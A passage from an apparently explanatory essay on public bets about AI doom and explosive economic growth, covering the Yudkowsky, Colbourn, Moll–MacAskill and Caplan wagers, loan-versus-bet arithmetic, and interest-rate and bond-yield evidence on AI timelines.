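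Caplan regarded the wager mainly as a bet that real interest rates (after inflation) would stay below 5.5%. At 5.5%, he could have doubled his $100 by 2030 without betting. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than the catastrophe Yudkowsky bet on.

His remark points to a weakness in advance-payment bets. In an ordinary bet, anyone can calculate the implied probability from the stakes. In an advance-payment bet, the break-even probability also depends on the believer's discount rate, which nobody else can see. The table shows the lowest probability of extinction at which the believer gains, for this bet and for the later one between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn. In both, the believer repays double the money if humanity survives.

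| Believer's yearly discount rate, after inflation | Yudkowsky (13 years) | Colbourn (3.67 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Gains at any probability | 29% |

An onlooker who doesn't know Yudkowsky's discount rate can infer almost nothing about his beliefs from the longer bet. Yudkowsky himself wrote, in a comment under Caplan's announcement, that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his bets. He wanted Caplan's luck to help humanity survive, and the terms obliged Caplan to say so in public.

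Another commenter reported that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives. This bet is a better test of the danger than Caplan's because it doesn't depend on when the AI arrives. Caplan wins his if dangerous AI arrives after 2029, even if it then kills everyone.

### Grilo and Colbourn

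The second bet was a hundred times larger. Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year. He had given most of his donations to a fund that supports AI safety, but now preferred animal welfare and wanted to raise more money for it.

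Under the terms set out in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, increased in line with US consumer prices since April 2024. They must pay in January 2028, either to Grilo or to an organisation he names. His first choice of organisation was The Humane League. A catastrophe that spared even one heir would not cancel the debt.

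Grilo treated the payment as an investment. Shares have returned about 5% a year after inflation over the long run, or 20% over the 3.67 years of the bet. Since full repayment would double his money, he needed to expect at least 60% of it to arrive for the bet to match shares, and he expected 90%.

Colbourn's stated beliefs only just justified the bet. He saw about a 50% chance that doom would spare him the repayment. At those odds he would break even with no discounting, and expect to gain about €1,600 at a discount rate of 5%. But he also said he expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double if people survived. Anyone who expects that can profit by borrowing on these terms even if they think extinction is impossible. One critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out that such a person is betting on high returns to capital and not really on doom.

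### Why a loan is usually better

When Caplan announced his bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would not have to be repaid either if the world ended.

His question contains the main objection to advance-payment bets. A bank is repaid only if people survive, just as Caplan is. A believer who borrows 1 unit at a yearly interest rate r expects to repay (1 − p)(1 + r)^T. Under the bet she expects to repay (1 − p)k. The chance of survival appears in both and cancels out, so the bet is cheaper only if

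k < (1 + r)^T

and p makes no difference. A person who is certain of doom and a person who thinks it absurd should choose between the bet and the loan in the same way.

By this standard Yudkowsky did quite well, since his bet amounted to an unsecured loan at 5.5% above inflation. Colbourn's amounted to a loan at about 21% above inflation. Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. He also doubted that the bet would help anyone with savings. A believer who already has more money than she will spend before extinction gains nothing from more cash.

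Colbourn replied that he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose the collateral. The bet was still more expensive than borrowing at either rate, since a €10,000 loan grows over 3.67 years to about €14,200 at 10% and €16,700 at 15%, both well below the bet's €20,000 plus inflation. His argument works better for the five-year version he preferred, which costs about 15% a year above inflation.

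He also thought that a euro given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than two euros given in 2028. That is a reason to raise money early, but a loan would also do that.

His main reason was publicity. He wanted to show that he was serious, and he thought the bet worthwhile if it got even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. A bank loan would have attracted no attention. He would have preferred to bet against someone who wanted to speed AI up, because a wager with a fellow effective altruist was a weaker signal.

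I think the publicity defence succeeds as a reason for Colbourn to bet, but it makes the bet a poorer guide to his beliefs.

 

If the attention was worth €3,000 to Colbourn, the break-even probability at a 5% discount rate falls from 40% to 22%. One commenter thought it slightly bad for people to accept financially losing bets for publicity and then present them as statements of belief. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money.

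Grilo answered the loan objection differently. He argued that if loans are cheaper than the bet, the believer should borrow until further credit costs as much as the bet, and then take the bet as well. This is sound advice for the believer, but it means that her willingness to bet depends on how much credit she has left, which has little to do with AI.

### Default and collateral

The sceptic has to trust the believer to pay years later, after she has spent the money. Colbourn had said that only "an immoral sociopath" would ignore the disgrace of not paying. One commenter argued that a believer who still expects extinction has every reason to spend her remaining money on preventing it, and to worry about her reputation only if she survives, which she thinks unlikely. Colbourn replied that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger. He also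 said he valued his public reputation more than the sums involved. Grilo expected the world to look about as risky in 2027 as it had in 2024, so he did not think Colbourn would become desperate.

Collateral would protect the sceptic, but it can remove the believer's reason to bet. If she must lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, she could do more for her cause by donating some of the €20,000 directly. Colbourn replied that he gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years, so he wanted to keep about half his money for later anyway.

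A house makes better collateral because the owner can keep renting it out while it secures the debt. Colbourn was willing to sell a rental property to cover bets of up to $250,000, but he had heard that a contract using it as security would probably be unenforceable. He had advertised similar terms on X for about a year before Grilo approached him, and had found one taker, for about $30.

*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a second agreement, made in March 2025, under which bruce donated $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion people were alive on each date. The parties wrote the agreement as a conditional gift, hoping a court would be more likely to enforce it than a wager, and published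 a template for others. Colbourn repays only one and a half times the donation, but part of it fell due after 16 months, so the cost is still about 20% a year above inflation. The instalments also let the sceptic find out early whether the believer pays.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, wanted to bet on his short timelines but concluded that money was the wrong stake. In 2020 he gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. He meant the moment when people like him could no longer influence how AI turned out, which might come well before anyone died. Money would be worth almost nothing to him after that, so winnings paid later were no use to him at any odds. A low-interest loan would be better for him than a bet that paid him in advance.

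He needed knowledge and help for his research, not money, and he doubted that he could buy either. So he suggested an exchange of effort. Capable people with longer timelines would act for five years as if his timelines were correct, and afterwards he would act as if theirs were.

Grilo later offered Kokotajlo an ordinary even-odds bet on whether superintelligent AI, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo declined and compared the offer to a bet on nuclear war. He said that even if he thought war 60% likely, he would not care about receiving $10,000 just after the government told everyone to seek shelter.

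His objection can be quantified. Let p be his probability that superintelligence arrives, and v the value to him of a dollar after it arrives, relative to a dollar if it does not. At even odds, he expects to gain only if pv is greater than 1 − p, or p exceeds 1/(1 + v). If a dollar keeps its full value, he needs to be more than 50% confident. If it keeps a tenth of its value, he needs about 91%, and if it keeps a hundredth, about 99%.

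Grilo disputed that v was so low. He argued that donors ought to move money between causes and periods until a dollar does the same good everywhere, and that Kokotajlo would have to show which mistakes the big funders were making. Kokotajlo replied that charitable spending is nowhere near that efficient. Grilo also preferred to compare the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when it was still possible to reduce the danger. Kokotajlo granted that donations might still do some good, but thought most important decisions about AI safety would already have been made by the time Metaculus declared that superintelligence existed.

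Grilo's best answer was that they could choose a later deadline. Suppose v is a tenth. Kokotajlo would then accept any deadline by which he was more than 91% sure of superintelligence, and Grilo would accept any deadline by which he thought it less than 50% likely. If their timelines are far enough apart, some deadlines satisfy both, unless money becomes completely worthless, which Kokotajlo did not claim. But the deadline might have to be decades away, and a bet that settles then is little use for checking a forecast about 2028.

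### Interest rates as a market's forecast

If every loan is partly a bet on survival, the interest rate is the price of that bet, and investors trade on it every day. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to read the market's timeline for transformative AI. They started from a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead, and σ measures how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. People who expect to be much richer later, or dead, have less reason to save now, so there is less money to lend and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

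The risk of extinction affects borrowing through the same arithmetic as Colbourn's bet. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year expects to repay only half of what she owes, so she should want to borrow at any real interest rate below 100%.

Chow and colleagues then put forecasts of AI into a model in which transformative AI brings either extinction or 30% growth. A 50% chance of its arrival by 2027 would have raised the 30-year real interest rate by 13 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2032 by 6.5 points. The American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and rates in their data had never gone above 5%. In their main case, raising the chance of extinction on arrival from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Interest rates might therefore show when investors expect transformative AI, but not whether they expect it to cause extinction.

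Chow and colleagues drew a challenge from this: either the market is right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or the market is wrong and people who expect it sooner can profit. They can bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates rise, or borrow cheaply and spend the money now. The first strategy fails if AI kills everyone before other investors notice the danger. The second doesn't depend on other investors noticing, but it requires a lender, and Colbourn had trouble finding one.

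The theory has better evidence for its claim about growth than for its claim about extinction. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) combined yields on inflation-linked bonds with professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. They relied on studies of individuals for the claim about extinction because nobody has comparable data on it. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But the people in these studies faced only their own deaths, not the end of the world, and their choices did not set a national interest rate.

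Critics have questioned whether interest rates would rise at all. One reader argued that someone who fears extinction should keep saving for the futures in which he survives, just as a losing card player should plan for the few cards that could still save him. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised the problem that "economic growth" is not really one thing. If growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones, people may want to save for the new ones. For example, someone who expects doctors to be able to reverse ageing in 2045 has a strong reason to save money until then.

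Interest rates also depend on how the gains from AI are distributed, and the economist Caleb Maresca has built models that predict opposite effects. In Maresca (2025), households expect wealth to determine their share of an automated economy, so they compete to accumulate it beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In his later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues had already considered inequality and thought it overrated, because the rich own most assets and their wish to spend early would dominate. Maresca's second result suggests that they were too quick to discount it, and it weakens any inference from low rates to long timelines.

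Real interest rates have risen since the original argument. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. It has risen a little over one percentage point since the end of 2022, which is about what his model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But he thought the fight against inflation was the more likely cause. He claimed only that markets were not confidently predicting growth of 10% or 30% any time soon, and said even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

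### Bond yields around model releases

Because many things affect interest rates, economists have also looked at how rates move after AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors treated each release as a sign that transformation was closer, the Ramsey rule would predict higher yields. Yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

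To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time using a window of 15 trading days either side of the release, and 13% of the time using 30 days either side. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the median AGI date on Metaculus moved earlier, but did not change significantly around the 13 where it moved later. The pattern holds when any single date is removed, but removing certain pairs or trios of dates makes it statistically insignificant.

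In a simple model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. That is hard to believe. For the probability to fall so far, investors must have started at 2.9% a year or more in late 2022, which implies a chance of nearly 60% over thirty years. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large, and they discuss other explanations:

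- AI may shift wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's second model.
- It may enrich households that save most of what they gain, which increases the supply of savings.
- It may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against an American default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

A second study makes the result look less general. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The two kinds of model use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from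 AI rather than to how soon it would transform the economy.

The studies also disagree about the role of timelines. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and releases that pushed it back, while Andrews and Farboodi found their effect only among releases that brought it closer. Both studies had few events, and by 2025 the releases came so close together that their event windows overlapped heavily. The bond market seems to react to new models, but neither study can establish whether it is reacting to a change in anyone's timeline.

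## Wagers on explosive economic growth

A bet on GDP tests growth directly, whereas interest rates also respond to inflation, saving habits and government debt. Both sides should also be alive when the bet is settled, and no panel has to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-calibre", because a government agency publishes GDP figures every quarter.

On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on explosive growth on X, and by the 16th five people had agreed to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Three of them bet that American real GDP per person will rise at least 15% within a year, at some point before the end of 2033. American GDP per person grew by about 2% a year over the twentieth century. Of the three, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked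 $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The odds are four to one, which implies a probability of 20%.

Tabarrok, who called a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote on Marginal Revolution that neither side was bullshitting here. He would side with Moll.

### What each clause prevents

The main rule compares each quarter with the best quarter at least a year before it. If G is real GDP per person, the fast-growth side wins as soon as some quarter Q satisfies

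G(Q) ≥ 1.15 × (the highest G in any quarter up to Q − 4)

If the rule compared Q only with the same quarter a year earlier, a recovery from a slump could be enough to win the bet. In the second quarter of 2021, American GDP was about 12% higher than a year before, mainly because the economy had reopened after the first Covid lockdowns. Moll posted the peak rule, which protects his side against such a recovery. The rule also makes the bet harder to win if an AI boom follows a crash. If GDP per person falls from 100 to 90, it must reach 115 a year later to count, which takes growth of 28%.

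MacAskill posted the rule that only human beings count as population, which protects him from a change in official statistics. If statisticians ever included AI systems in the population, and counted as many of them as there are Americans, GDP per person would halve on paper, even during a boom. Under the same rule, however, a disaster that killed 13% of the population and left output intact would raise GDP per person by 15%, and the fast-growth side would win.

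The bettors named a single data series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that publishes American GDP, so neither side can later choose a more favorable measure. Because the BEA revises its figures, they also specified which version counts. A release showing growth above 15.5% settles the bet at once, regardless of later revisions. If the release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the BEA's third estimate of that quarter. This protects only against small revisions, since a first estimate of 15.6% would pay out even if the third were 14%.

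If the bettors disagree about the result, or the BEA drops the series, a neutral arbiter decides. Under the terms, the arbiter is "to be chosen late", presumably a slip for "later". Putting off the choice avoids naming someone who may die or take a side by 2033. But whoever is about to lose can then reject every candidate, and the terms include no way to appoint an arbiter if the bettors can't agree on one.

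All stakes are in August 2026 dollars and rise with consumer prices. Without this adjustment, 3% annual inflation would cut the real value of Moll's winnings by about a fifth by early 2034.

Nobody deposits any money, and the bettors rely on honour and reputation. Escrow would guarantee payment but make the bet pointless for the sceptics. If Moll locked up $40,000 until early 2034 in an account that paid no interest, he would give up about $13,500 in interest at 4%, more than the $10,000 he can win. To limit the damage from a default, the bettors wrote three separate contracts, one between MacAskill and Moll, one between Albanie and Ho, and one between Cohen and Ho, so that nobody is liable for anyone else's debt. Albanie and Cohen still depend on Ho for a combined $200,000.

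The bet may have grown since August. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) summarises a November account by the economist Arnold Kling, in which Moll stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. According to Kling, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson supports Moll's.

### When four to one does not mean 20%

The implied probability of 20% assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettor in both outcomes. Kokotajlo refused to bet on superintelligence because it would not be, and a milder form of his objection applies here. If a dollar in the fast-growth world is worth m times as much to MacAskill as a dollar in the ordinary one, he breaks even at the probability p for which 4mp = 1 − p, or

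p = 1/(1 + 4m)

With m at 1 this gives 20%. With m at 0.5 it gives one third, and with m at 0.25 it gives one half.

The formula also applies to Moll, with his own m. If both men thought a dollar would be worth half as much in a boom, Moll could sensibly take the bet even if he put the chance of explosive growth at 30%, while MacAskill could not if he put it at 25%. An onlooker who infers from the odds that MacAskill's estimate is above 20% and Moll's is below it may therefore be wrong about either of them.

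The value of m depends on what happens to the bettor. Economists commonly assume that a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, a person whose income is 15% higher in the boom than it would otherwise have been has an m of 0.87 and a break-even probability of only 22%. The bet pays out when the first qualifying figure appears, before many years of fast growth can accumulate, which helps to keep m near 1. An investor whose AI shares have multiplied in value would have a much lower m, and someone who has just lost a job to AI might have an m above 1. Adjusting the winnings for consumer prices preserves what they can buy but doesn't account for how much the winner needs them.

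MacAskill's m is harder to guess. If he wins, Moll pays the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to human survival. The money could be unusually valuable during a growth explosion, or it could arrive after the important decisions have been made.

### Stakes in shares, and a judge in his own case

Caplan has made two bets on growth, and each deals with a weakness in the design that Moll and MacAskill later used.

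The first bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, is between Caplan and Matthew Barnett, who had lost his wager on benchmarks a few months earlier. Barnett wins if, in any single year before 2043, real gross world product (the world's total output) exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Caplan then owes him the value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on 27 July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan the value of $500 invested in the index on the same day. Caplan chose shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right.

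Let R be the value of the shares in the explosive outcome divided by their value in the ordinary one. Barnett's break-even probability is then

p = 1/(1 + 4mR)

If explosive growth cut the worth of a dollar to a quarter of what it was but made shares four times as valuable, the two effects would cancel and the break-even point would return to 20%. Indexing also means that money doesn't have to sit idle. Caplan can buy $2,000 of an index fund and hold it, earning the normal return and knowing that it will cover his debt.

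The drawback is that nobody knows R. Profits from AI may go to private or foreign companies, or higher interest rates may hold share prices down. If shares did not respond at all and m were a quarter, Barnett would need to be 50% confident. An onlooker now has to guess two quantities instead of one. Indexing also suits some believers badly, because their investments will already have made them rich if they win the bet. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that the investment advice he hears from people worried about AI is mostly to buy, including options that pay only if the stock market soars.

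Barnett and Caplan may also have had different thresholds in mind. The terms require output to reach 130% of its previous peak, a rise of 30%. But when Caplan explained his scepticism, he asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade, which would fit a rise of 130%. He may have been exaggerating, but if he misread the terms, his bet is much riskier than he thought.

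Caplan's second bet is with Holden Karnofsky, who first defined transformative AI. Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad, so he wanted a bet that would pay him in either case. Caplan sets out the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky receives $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky believes that he would have lost this bet in every earlier 20-year period in history.

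The bet is on output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If misaligned AI systems were building enormous quantities of things in outer space for their own purposes, Caplan has promised to count them, even if official statistics leave them out. The bet therefore doesn't depend on how statistical agencies measure output, but Caplan has to estimate the output of an economy nobody has measured, and he loses $5,000 if he finds for Karnofsky. The standard favours Karnofsky, because Caplan need only find it *plausible* that a condition was true. Caplan's reputation for honest betting also matters more to him than the stake. Still, one reader wondered what would happen if output reached 3.99 times its 2024 level.

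| | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | Barnett against Caplan | Karnofsky against Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers win if | US real GDP per person rises 15% above its earlier peak within a year, by the end of 2033 | World output rises 30% above its earlier yearly peak in a single year, before 2043 | World output quadruples or halves from its 2024 level, by the end of 2044 |
| Believers' stake against sceptics' | $60,000 against $240,000 | $500 against $2,000 | $1,000 against $5,000 |
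| Implied probability | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Stakes rise with | Consumer prices | The S&P 500 | Consumer prices |
| Who rules on disputes | An arbiter, not yet chosen | Terms name nobody | Caplan, or a backup if he dies |

The dollar problem is worse for Karnofsky's stake. At 3% growth, world output would be about 1.8 times its 2024 level by 2044. If it quadruples instead, the average person has 2.2 times as much income as they would at 3% growth, m is about 0.45, and Karnofsky needs to be about 31% confident of winning to break even, instead of 17%. In a collapse, a dollar might matter far more to him, provided Caplan could still pay. The terms also don't specify a cause, so Karnofsky would win if a nuclear war halved world output, even though nobody would learn anything about AI from that.

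### Why Moll expects to win

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and fellow economist Alex Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already under way, but they deny that GDP will follow quickly. They consider growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be more than double the recent rate.

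They ask readers to think about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, even though doubling sounds like a lot. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

This is a good argument against *sustained* double-digit growth, but Moll would lose the bet after only one such year. One year of 15% growth and six of 3% would leave Americans 37% richer, about the same as the 38% from seven years at 4.7%, which is within Moll and Imas's own baseline. Moll therefore also needs the gains to arrive smoothly. The essay's reason for expecting this is that the economy takes time to absorb new technology.

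Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows an explosion. Normally each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to run them. If machines can do the workers' jobs as well, that limit disappears and output grows in proportion to the stock of machines. In the simplest model of this kind, growth is

g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With rough American values of a fifth, a third and 5%, growth comes to less than 2%. Double both s and A, and it comes to about 22%. An economist can therefore produce an explosion on paper with changes that look fairly modest.

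For it to happen in practice, Moll and Imas argue, five assumptions must all hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

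If each of the five assumptions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only 17% of the time, and Moll should take the bet if a dollar is worth the same to him whether he wins or loses. At 80% each, all five would hold 33% of the time, and he should refuse. The assumptions are probably not independent, because AI that automates research would also speed up automation elsewhere, which makes it more likely that all five hold.

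The second assumption is the least obvious. GDP growth is the average growth of the economy's parts, weighted by spending on each. Suppose AI makes half the economy grow at 30% a year while the other half, perhaps nursing, housing and live music, grows at 2%. Overall growth is 16%, enough to win the bet. But as the automated goods get cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them. If that share falls to a fifth, overall growth is only 7.6%, even though each part grows as fast as before.

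Agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent because higher productivity made corn so cheap. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Ben Jones on an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine in 2018.

Caplan's reasons overlap with these, but he puts most weight on politics. He expects permits and regulation to slow AI as they slowed nuclear power, and doubts that any AI could talk regulators out of it. A reader answered that countries that refuse to be persuaded could be outcompeted.

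### The case for an explosion

MacAskill set out his side with Fin Moorhouse a year and a half before the bet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. In their account, AI that matches human thinkers would first bring a burst of new technology. An industrial explosion would follow, as automated factories and robots built more factories and robots.

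*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the fullest economic version of the argument. Its main mechanism relies on the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it doubles its output even with the old technology, and the extra people also invent things, so output more than doubles. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. That loop broke when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can immediately turn output into more of them. Barnett similarly argues in his bet with Caplan that a factory can make computers much faster than parents can raise children, and that copying software is cheaper still.

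History gives this some support. Income per person can't have grown at 2% a year for long before the nineteenth century, because projecting that rate backwards soon gives incomes too low to survive on. Growth has therefore sped up greatly at least once, so the 2% rate isn't fixed.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. This estimate gives MacAskill only limited support, because someone could accept it and still place nearly all of that probability after 2033. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI has automated most tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy gave 10–20%. Besiroglu had earlier bet against rapid progress on benchmarks, so he doubted that AI would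 arrive soon but thought it would probably transform the economy when it did.

Some models produce explosive growth with much less than full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe one in which automating 30% of tasks can push growth above 20%. But as Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) points out, a recent model by Jones and Tonetti produces growth that heads towards infinity under some assumptions and business as usual under others. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews the physicist Damon Binder about his case for an industrial explosion. Vasco Grilo, who bet against extinction, made a similar complaint about Binder's case. He thought Binder had shown that an explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

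### How far apart the forecasts are

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth between 2025 and 2035. Almost all economists and official institutions expect an effect below 3% a year, while people in the AI industry expect much more, up to about 30%. Entrants in a 2022 forecasting tournament were similarly divided over the chance of 15% world growth by 2100.

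The industry's growth forecasts differ so much that some could come true and still lose Moll's bet. According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of growth of 30% or more, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. If the American economy grew by 12% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would more than double. Amodei would be right and Moll and Imas's essay would be badly wrong, but Moll would still collect his $10,000.

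Not everyone holds the views typical of their profession. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) profiles Anton Korinek, an economist now leading research at Anthropic, who warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Barnett, despite his enthusiasm, put his median date for growth above 5% at 2035–2040 in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. That is compatible with his bet on 30% growth by 2043, because he needs only a 20% chance of winning, but it leaves little time for growth to accelerate from 5% to 30%.

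Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry generalise from the extraordinary change around them, and also mention motivated reasoning. People there could reply that economists generalise from a century of 2% growth.

### Would GDP show it?

A bet on growth tests whether AI has transformed the economy only as well as GDP measures that change. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate and understate AI's contribution at the same time. It includes companies' huge spending on data centres, which may overstate what AI contributes at first. But companies often book the cost of training a model as a running expense, so the statistics don't treat it as investment, and the wider productivity gains may not show up either. If spending on construction grew fast enough, MacAskill's side could in principle win before AI had changed many people's work.

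Statisticians also have to decide how much AI has improved since last year, and that decision could determine who wins the bet. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* describes a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada. They estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, and that its output, adjusted for quality, was growing by about 2,600% a year. Official GDP shows almost none of that growth.

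A rough calculation shows what would happen if it were. The BEA keeps updating the weights in its index, so a sector adds approximately its share of GDP times the logarithm of its growth factor. The AI sector's share was about 0.8%, and output that grows by 2,600% is 27 times as large:

0.008 × ln 27 ≈ 0.026

That would have added nearly three percentage points to American growth. If the sector reached a little over 4% of GDP and kept growing at the same pace, it would produce 15% growth on its own. The BEA does not adjust for quality in this way, and Moll and MacAskill agreed to follow its series whatever method it uses. The outcome of their wager could therefore depend on a technical choice by an agency that is not party to it.

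GDP can also fail to measure what people care about most. A cheap pill that cured cancer might lower GDP by replacing expensive treatment. Moll and Imas concede that GDP may not fully capture AI's welfare gains, so Moll could win the wager in a world that most people would call transformed.

Bettors have tried several ways around this. Karnofsky chose a judge who can go beyond official figures. Before his bet with Caplan, Barnett made a similar one with Ted Sanders, which he can also win if world energy consumption rises 30% above its previous peak in a single year. Explosive industrial growth that statisticians overlooked would still use energy, but the Caplan bet omits this condition. The writer Freddie deBoer prefers a long list of economic conditions to any single number.

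### What the loser would have to concede

If no quarter qualifies, MacAskill will owe $10,000 but will need to change his mind only a little. He would have to give up the view that explosive growth was likely by 2033, if he held it, but the bet was worth taking even if he thought the chance was only about 20%. The argument he made with Moorhouse about a century of progress in a decade could still hold with a later starting date.

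Moll would have more to explain if he lost, because growth of 15% would contradict the central claim of his essay. He would have to say which of the five assumptions he had wrongly doubted, unless the cause was something like a statistical change or a fall in population. But winning would not prove the essay right, because its claim covers growth above 10% and runs until at least 2036.

As with the Olympiad gold medal, a reader would learn more from the unlikely result than from the likely one. If explosive growth by 2033 has a 40% chance under one theory and a 5% chance under a rival, someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely would be 89% confident in the first if explosive growth happened, but only 61% confident in the second if it didn't.

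Only the bet between Karnofsky and Caplan requires the loser to admit defeat in public, within three months of a clear result. If either man dies before the bet is settled, nobody owes any money, but a backup judge will still name the winner.

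## Offers to bet that were refused or ignored

MacAskill and Moll each found someone to take the other side, but many public challenges to bet get no taker. The challenger then usually says that the forecaster doesn't believe his own forecast. Gary Marcus has said this about Elon Musk, and Freddie deBoer said something similar about the blogger Scott Alexander.

### Marcus's offers to Musk

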